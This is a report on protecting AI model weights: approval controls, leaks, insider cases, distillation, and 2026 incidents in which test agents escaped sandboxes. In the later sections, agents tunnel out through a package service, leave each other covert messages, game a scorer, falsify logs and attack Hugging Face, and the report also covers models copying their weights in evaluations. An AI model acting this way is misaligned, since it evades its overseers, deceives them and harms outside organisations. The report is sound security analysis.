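The expiry may help as much as the second approval. Suppose 100 employees each need the weights two days a month. If they all have permanent access, an intruder who takes over any of their accounts can reach the weights at once. If each permission lasts one day, only about seven accounts have access at any moment. The security team also has just 200 permissions a month to check, each with two names, a time and a reason. Anthropic lists this easier monitoring among the benefits.

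The two-person rule controls who can open the weights, but an engineer with a good reason to open them can also copy them unless something else limits what leaves the machine.

### How a second approval fails

Two dishonest employees can easily defeat the rule if one can choose the other as approver. Suppose a state has placed two agents among 200 people who can make and approve requests. If the system picks approvers at random, one agent's request has a 0.5% chance of reaching the other. Over 100 requests, the chance that at least one reaches the other agent rises to 40%. Random choice therefore helps a lot against a single attempt but much less against patient agents whose jobs give them a routine reason to make requests. Anthropic does not say how it chooses the second person.

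Honest approvers can also miss a bad request. Someone who has approved 500 requests without finding a bad one probably won't study the next one closely, and an engineer who wants to steal weights knows which reasons sound normal. A security team could test its approvers with fake requests they should refuse, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails.

An outside attacker can take over two accounts instead of recruiting two people. If each takeover has a 30% chance of success and the two are independent, the attacker gets both accounts 9% of the time. But colleagues use the same kinds of laptops and software, so an attack that works on one machine will often work on the other, and the chance of getting both could be much closer to 30%. The physical key doesn't prevent this, because an attacker who controls a laptop can wait until its owner has logged in.

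Attackers may also trick the second person into approving a request. thezvi reports in *AI #192* that red-teamers (specialists who simulate attacks) got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat service, through flaws in other companies' products. An intruder there could learn how employees word their requests and ask for an approval in a colleague's name.

Most requests for the weights, however, come from inference servers, which load them automatically through service accounts. These accounts belong to programs, so a two-person rule for employees does not cover them. Anyone who can change the program can make it copy the weights, so code changes also need a second person's approval. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, a cryptographic signature on each change, and a designated team for critical files.

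An administrator of the approval system can bypass it without sending a request if they can edit the list of approvers or grant permissions directly in the underlying cloud account. A developer can require two people for those actions too, but the cloud company's staff still control the machines that run both the approval system and the account.

### When the reviewer is a copy of the suspect

Anthropic also uses Claude to help review code. In 2025, Claude assisted with routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, and made it quicker to re-check minor updates to changes that reviewers had already approved. This makes sense as a defence against human attackers, because fatigue does not affect a model and it may well catch things that a tired colleague would approve.

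The two-person rule is a much weaker safeguard if the model is the suspect. If one copy of Claude writes a change and another reviews it, the log lists an author and a reviewer, but the same weights produced both decisions. Suppose a human reviewer and Claude each miss 20% of hidden flaws. If their misses are independent, only 4% of flaws get past both. If one copy of Claude planted the flaws and the reviewing copy cooperates, Claude's review adds nothing, and the 20% that the human misses get through. Even more get through if the human relies on Claude's verdict.

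Reducing human review of minor updates is risky, because a model could get a harmless change approved by a person and then add the harmful part in a small correction. Code labelled "less sensitive" can also run next to the decrypted weights, as a library that formats log messages does if the inference program uses it. A developer could keep most of the time savings by requiring a person to read any code that can run where the weights are readable and letting Claude help with the rest. A model from another company could provide a further check, since it is less likely to share Claude's aims or blind spots.

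### Two leaks from outside the developer's walls

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer has publicly confirmed the theft of model weights that it had not shared outside the company. The two best-known leaks involved copies that the developers had given to outsiders.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It considered each researcher's application before sending them the weights. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The leak was public from the start, so Meta did not have to detect it.

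None of the four controls would have stopped this leak, since the weights left Meta's network with Meta's permission. A second approver would have seen the same respectable application as the first. The weakness was the number of recipients. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, 1,000 recipients give a 63% chance of at least one leak. Meta could have prevented the leak by keeping the weights and letting researchers use the model over a network, but the researchers would have had less freedom to study it. Four months later, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

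In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model.

That employee had access because the customer had a copy of the model, so two-party control at Mistral could not have prevented the leak, though the same rule at the customer might have. Confidential computing fits this case best, because it could have let the customer run the model without giving its staff a readable file. Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, but did not say whether it had identified the employee.

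The leak also shows that a degraded copy is worth taking. People were happy to use the uploaded files even though they held the weights at reduced precision. The largest was just under 50 GB, about a third of the size of the 16-bit weights.

### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres. For about a year from May 2022, he uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account, and he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left. He did not take model weights, but according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), he took more than 2,000 pages, including designs for Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips.

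Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's first upload. The 2024 indictment alleges that he pasted material into a notes program and converted it to PDF files before uploading it, which helped him avoid detection. Google became suspicious in December 2023, when it detected further uploads made while he was in China. It later learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up, and only then searched its network records and found the earlier uploads.

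An upload cap would not have stopped him. At 3 KB a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to 6 MB, which even a research network limited to 2.1 GB a day could send in four minutes. LLaMA's largest file, about 130 GB, would take two months. Two-party control would also have been impractical, because engineers read such documents every day and could not ask for a second approval each time. Blocking uploads from work computers to personal accounts would have closed the route he used, and giving each engineer access to fewer documents would have left him less to take.

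Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding had an intern use his Google badge several times so that he seemed to be in the office while he was promoting his start-up in China. This matters for two-party control because a physical security key, like a badge, shows that it is present but not who is holding it. Requiring a fingerprint or PIN helps if the owner has lost the key, but less if the owner is cooperating with the person using it.

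A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and a payment of more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

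Employers count on the fear of prison to deter insiders. A prison sentence of under a year, imposed more than two years after the indictment, is a weak deterrent for someone who hopes to build a company on the stolen material, and probably a weaker one for an agent who plans to leave the country.

### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

The newest public insider case is still before the courts. Federal prosecutors accuse an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. His lawyer says he will fight the charges, according to Entrepreneur's *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room*.

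According to the FBI's complaint, someone plugged the thumb-sized device into the back of a television around 28 September 2026. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that a specialist team found it two days later while searching the room for surveillance equipment. OpenAI used its own models to analyse the device and trace it to the engineer. The company then restricted his access in stages and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

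None of the four controls addresses a microphone in a meeting room. A routine physical search found this one in two days, whereas detection through network records took 19 months at Google. The microphone was allegedly meant to record conversation, which is consistent with the view of RAND's experts that know-how is easier to steal than weights.

The complaint also alleges that the engineer spent about a month asking an AI productivity agent about meeting-room calendars and capabilities, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. A colleague might have wondered why he wanted to know. An agent that answers any employee's questions removes that informal check unless someone reviews the questions. Its logs can still help investigators afterwards.

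### Why the public record is so short

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers published the files. A government that steals weights for its own use has good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer may not notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place and doesn't interrupt the service. A developer that does notice may have no duty to tell the public, and disclosing the theft could hurt its standing with customers and investors.

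The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose that each secret theft has a 10% chance of becoming public within a few years. There would then be a 59% chance that none of five thefts became public in that time, and a 35% chance that none of ten did. The 10% is only an illustration, but a lower figure would make the lack of a confirmed theft even weaker evidence.

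Attempts that fail also tend to stay secret, so the record doesn't show how often the controls work. The recorded cases probably overrepresent people who were careless or who kept the stolen material where investigators could find it, and a skilled insider working for a state would not resemble them.

Anthropic seems to take the threat seriously. It delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), a report on the documents for its stock-market listing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that, in the same filing, the company warns that people could get jobs there under false identities and that outsiders could pressure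 employees into sharing data. Anthropic discloses these as risks, not as things that have happened.

### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Publicly known cases mostly involve a developer's own employees or customers. The cloud companies that run the developer's servers are a harder case. In late 2025, a critic and members of Anthropic's staff argued over whether Anthropic's promises covered these companies.

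The argument was about the version of the policy then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Its promise covered corporate espionage teams and internal employees, but a footnote excluded sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Among insiders, the promise covered only those without such access, whom the footnote called basic.

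The critic read "insider" as someone who works for Anthropic. On that reading, an espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft is an outside attacker that Anthropic had promised to stop. Claude runs in those companies' data centres, so with a senior executive's approval such a team could get almost unlimited physical access to servers that hold decrypted weights. The critic thought the team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, and that Anthropic would therefore be breaking its own policy. The critic did not call this reckless, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would find such an attempt worth the risk within a year.

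Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Another employee at first said that the critic's scenario was outside the policy's scope. This employee understood "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, and cited a definition from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The critic objected that this definition could put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

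The employee then narrowed the claim, saying that sophisticated insiders were people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of them at Anthropic. Cloud workers who could touch the machines but were not authorised to access the weights were, the employee said, within the policy's scope after all, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them. The employee was not sure why the footnote referred to access to systems rather than to weights.

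| | Critic's reading | Anthropic employee's later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be an insider | People who work at Anthropic | Anyone with authorised access, including at partners |
| Sophisticated insider (excluded) | Anthropic staff who can reach systems that process weights | People authorised to access the weights |
| Cloud worker with physical access only | An outside attacker whom Anthropic promised to stop but can't | Covered by the promise, and probably stopped |

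The policy's wording supports the critic's view of who counts as an insider, because the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" and the policy deals with partners' environments separately. But its definition of a sophisticated insider is broader than the employee's later interpretation. If cloud staff count as insiders at all, a technician with standing access to an inference server fits the literal definition of the excluded group.

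By the end, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether cloud staff with physical access can get readable weights. A commenter defended the cloud companies by citing Amazon's Nitro system, which gives no Amazon employee, however senior, a way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. This is good evidence that a lone administrator or technician couldn't read the weights, but weaker evidence that a team with an executive's backing couldn't, since the company that builds such a system can also change it. The laboratory attacks on server memory also support the critic, because they need physical access and often control of the software, and a cloud company has both.

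Anthropic has the better case on motive, because a cloud company that stole a customer's model would risk criminal charges and the loss of its other customers' trust. Anthropic could still have avoided most of the dispute by stating in writing whether a cloud company's staff and executives were in scope. The employee promised to argue for a clearer text in the next version.

### Copying a model through its answers

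A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights, through distillation. This means training a less capable model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but leading American companies forbid rivals from distilling theirs.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling frontier AI models on a large scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

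An upload cap can't stop this. If the total were 10 billion tokens, at 4 bytes each, it would come to 40 GB. That is 1/39 the size of Kimi K3's weights, and about an hour's output for a service that sends 1 TB a day. Replaying the answers on a trusted machine wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the model did generate them.

Developers have to watch their customers instead. Unusual volumes or repetitive questions can reveal an imitator, but CyberScoop reports that, according to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many accounts and platforms. A developer still has a better chance of noticing distillation than a quiet theft of weights, because every request passes through its own service. This may be one reason why there has been a detailed public warning about distillation but not about weight theft.

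The imitator also gets less than a thief would, because it still has to pay for training and its model may match the original only on the kinds of questions it asked. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that such abilities might not last as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models for anyone to download. If the agencies are right, those files may already contain some abilities of closed American models, and they can't be recalled.

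Distillation works better when the imitator can see a model's reasoning, so developers usually hide it. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's method for condensing long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. OpenAI has since fixed it, according to thezvi.

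## Models that reached outside networks, and the monitoring of their traffic

Developers have to watch their own models' traffic as well as their customers'. An AI agent with a command line can open network connections and send data over them, much as an employee could. Monitoring of this traffic combines several measures:

| Measure | What it catches or stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted destinations | Connections to any other address | Misuse of an address on the list |
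| Forced routing through a checkpoint | Requests with a suspicious destination, size or content | Routes around the checkpoint, and harmful requests that look normal |
| Separate identity for each agent | Which agent did what | Agents that steal or create other accounts |
| Logs of tool calls and connections | The order of events | Anything the agent can falsify |
| Alarms on volume or destination | Large or unusual transfers | Small transfers to the usual places |
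| Automatic cut-off | Whatever sets off an alarm, without waiting for a person | Whatever the alarms miss |

Suppose 1,000 agents share one account, and an alarm goes off if any agent's machine sends out more than 10 GB a day. If each machine sends 1 GB a day, a terabyte leaves daily without setting off the alarm. A second alarm on the total would catch this, but the shared account wouldn't show which agents were responsible, so the developer would have to stop them all. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving machine accounts as few permissions as possible, short-lived credentials, and separate monitoring.

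### Why a permitted service is a way out

Agents that write code need packages of ready-made software, which programmers download from public collections. A developer that wants to keep its agents off the internet can run a package service inside its own network. When an agent requests a package, the service downloads it from the internet and keeps a copy.

The agent then has no internet connection, but the package service does. If a flaw lets the agent choose what the service fetches, the agent can reach the internet through the service. A log of the agent's connections would show only permitted traffic to the service, so the developer also has to restrict and log the service's connections.

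Such a service can carry messages even if it has no flaw. If agents can create folders in its storage, one agent can put a message in a folder's name for another to read.

Public websites on the permitted list cause a similar problem. A list that allows connections to Hugging Face allows them to every account there, including any that an intruder controls. A network checkpoint can tell the accounts apart only if it inspects the requests and has a list of the developer's accounts.

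### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on 21 July that the models could use the network only to install packages through an internal service. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

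The models found a previously unknown flaw in the package service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that the trouble had started two months earlier:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
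|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages in the package service and reached the internet through it | A team noticed both in late May, but the tests continued |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | An alarm led responders to the test, and on-call staff decided not to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential and resumed testing |
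| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alarm and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI thought its repairs in early July had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents got back onto the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service.

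The agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters. If a security team reviewed its logs once a day, the whole escalation could have happened between two reviews. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds.

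Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to pick out the serious security signals. The company cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

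OpenAI said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. There was an internal alarm on 19 July, but it concerned OpenAI's own systems and came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the alarm to the incident at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

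### What the agents were trying to do

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a fuller account and corrects OpenAI's initial statement that the agents were looking for test solutions. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed the upload cap in 2024, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

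About 1,200 agents found the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They then thought the automatic scorer might read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

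One agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, and others used them to get further. A monitor that judges each agent separately can miss a plan like this, because no single transcript contains all of it. Separate accounts would have helped only if the package service had also kept each agent's storage private.

Some agents also falsified records of their actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which the recorded command or its output didn't match what had happened. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI's technical report says that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied those transcripts. A developer can reduce the risk of falsified records by recording network traffic on a separate device that the agents can't control.

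### Whether any weights left OpenAI

There is no public evidence that the agents reached or sent out model weights. The technical report describes stolen credentials, private datasets and source code, but never mentions access to weights, even to rule it out. METR can't settle the question because the extent of the break-in was outside its remit.

The agents got far into OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Afterwards, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These precautions were sensible whether or not an agent had reached the weights.

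The largest transfer whose size OpenAI reports was a 731 MB private dataset, which moved into OpenAI's environment. OpenAI gives no total for outbound data.

### Access first, weights later

An upload cap would hardly have affected this break-in. A 731 MB file is less than a thousandth of a 1 TB daily cap, and commands and passwords are far smaller. Even the example limit of 2.1 GB a day for an isolated enclave would have let it through.

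An intruder can use small transfers to prepare a large one. It can look for a forgotten copy of the weights outside the capped zone, steal the key to an encrypted backup, or open a route that avoids the cap. The agents at OpenAI came close to opening such a route on 19 July, when they created new public entry points in the company's cloud network. These may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet. A cap on the old exits would not have applied to traffic through a new one. A cap in separate hardware, on a cable that all traffic has to use, would be much harder to avoid.

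Slow detection also uses up the delay that a cap creates. About eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and OpenAI's alarm on 19 July. If the agents had also had access to weights and could use 5% of a 1 TB daily cap, they could have sent out about 575 GB in that time. That is more than a third of Kimi K3's file, and enough for the whole file if they had first compressed it to a quarter of its size. With a limit of 2.1 GB a day, they could have sent only about 24 GB.

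An alarm on outbound data worked better in another case that month. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of models on hacking tasks, in which the models were deliberately given access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Investigators found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The activity had begun on 25 July, so detection took about three days. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

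### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the agents had been running. It no longer allows tests it considers high-risk to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, and it enforces this with two independent layers of network controls. It is also adding alarms on the volume of outbound data and planting decoys.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company is tightening access to model weights. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

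The biggest change to monitoring is that OpenAI now checks more of the reasoning that models write out before they act. It already had other AI models read such reasoning for signs of trouble, but not in these tests. It now requires this for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

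That rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. The alarm came at 12:03, and the agents had read the 956 secrets by 14:43. If staff had received a page within half an hour and taken another half-hour to decide, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03. An automatic cut-off would have been faster, and OpenAI is working towards one for severe cases, though a false alarm could then interrupt an expensive experiment.

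OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The monitor would probably do less well on the next incident, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

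METR's investigation also shows how a monitor of this kind can fail. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had them analysed by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. It often uncritically adopted the reviewed agent's view. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that the change was malicious. METR found no sign that the reviewing model was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

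Even a monitor that works perfectly is useless if nobody acts on its alarms. The alarm in June led responders to the right test 11 days before the agents returned to the internet, but staff let the test continue. OpenAI has since started to define who must respond to such alarms, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

### Copying weights when told to

Tests of self-exfiltration mostly measure what a model can do when asked. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divided self-exfiltration into four parts: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it and keeping the copy running. It tested these parts with 86 tasks in 20 groups.

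The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups when only the hardest versions were counted. Models could copy out weights when security was simple, but they struggled to pass identity checks at cloud companies and to keep copies running reliably. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

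Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandboxed computer was supposed to reach only a few chosen services, but the model got full internet access and sent the message. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The model did not show that it could reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems.

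Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that, in a test from May 2025, the model occasionally tried to copy its weights to an outside server when a fictional scenario gave it the chance. It did so mainly in extreme scenarios, such as when Anthropic was supposedly about to retrain it for clearly harmful purposes. The test shows that a model may try to copy its weights without a direct order, but it does not show that the model could have got past real defences.

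| Case | What people told the model to do | What it did unasked |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, 2025 | Carry out the steps of copying itself | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Act in a fictional scenario | Occasionally tried to copy its weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Escape and send a message | Published its method |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Exploit a given flaw in test software | Left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face |
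| AISI's agents, 2026 | Solve a hacking task with internet access | Acted against real people and organisations |

No case in the table combines all three elements of a real self-exfiltration: an attempt nobody asked for, real weights and real defences.

### Faulty tests or an early sign

One reading of the July incidents is that the testers set up their tests badly. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given the agents a shared credential, plenty of time and no safe way to give up. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers reduced the models' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. Out-Law reports that AISI's agents had internet access and that nobody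 had told them what they were not allowed to do there.

The other reading is that the incidents foreshadow self-exfiltration, and some of the evidence is hard to attribute to the tests. OpenAI's problems began during ordinary training. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break through the package service. In July, many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might help the group.

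The faulty set-up explains why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but it doesn't fully explain why so many of them attacked another company. Training is probably part of the reason. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded it for probing systems it wasn't supposed to touch, and that this behaviour became more common during the run.

OpenAI's report also describes an agent in training that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and training rewarded it for doing so. An agent that had to match another model's performance could take the same shortcut by copying that model's weights, even if it had no wish to escape or survive.
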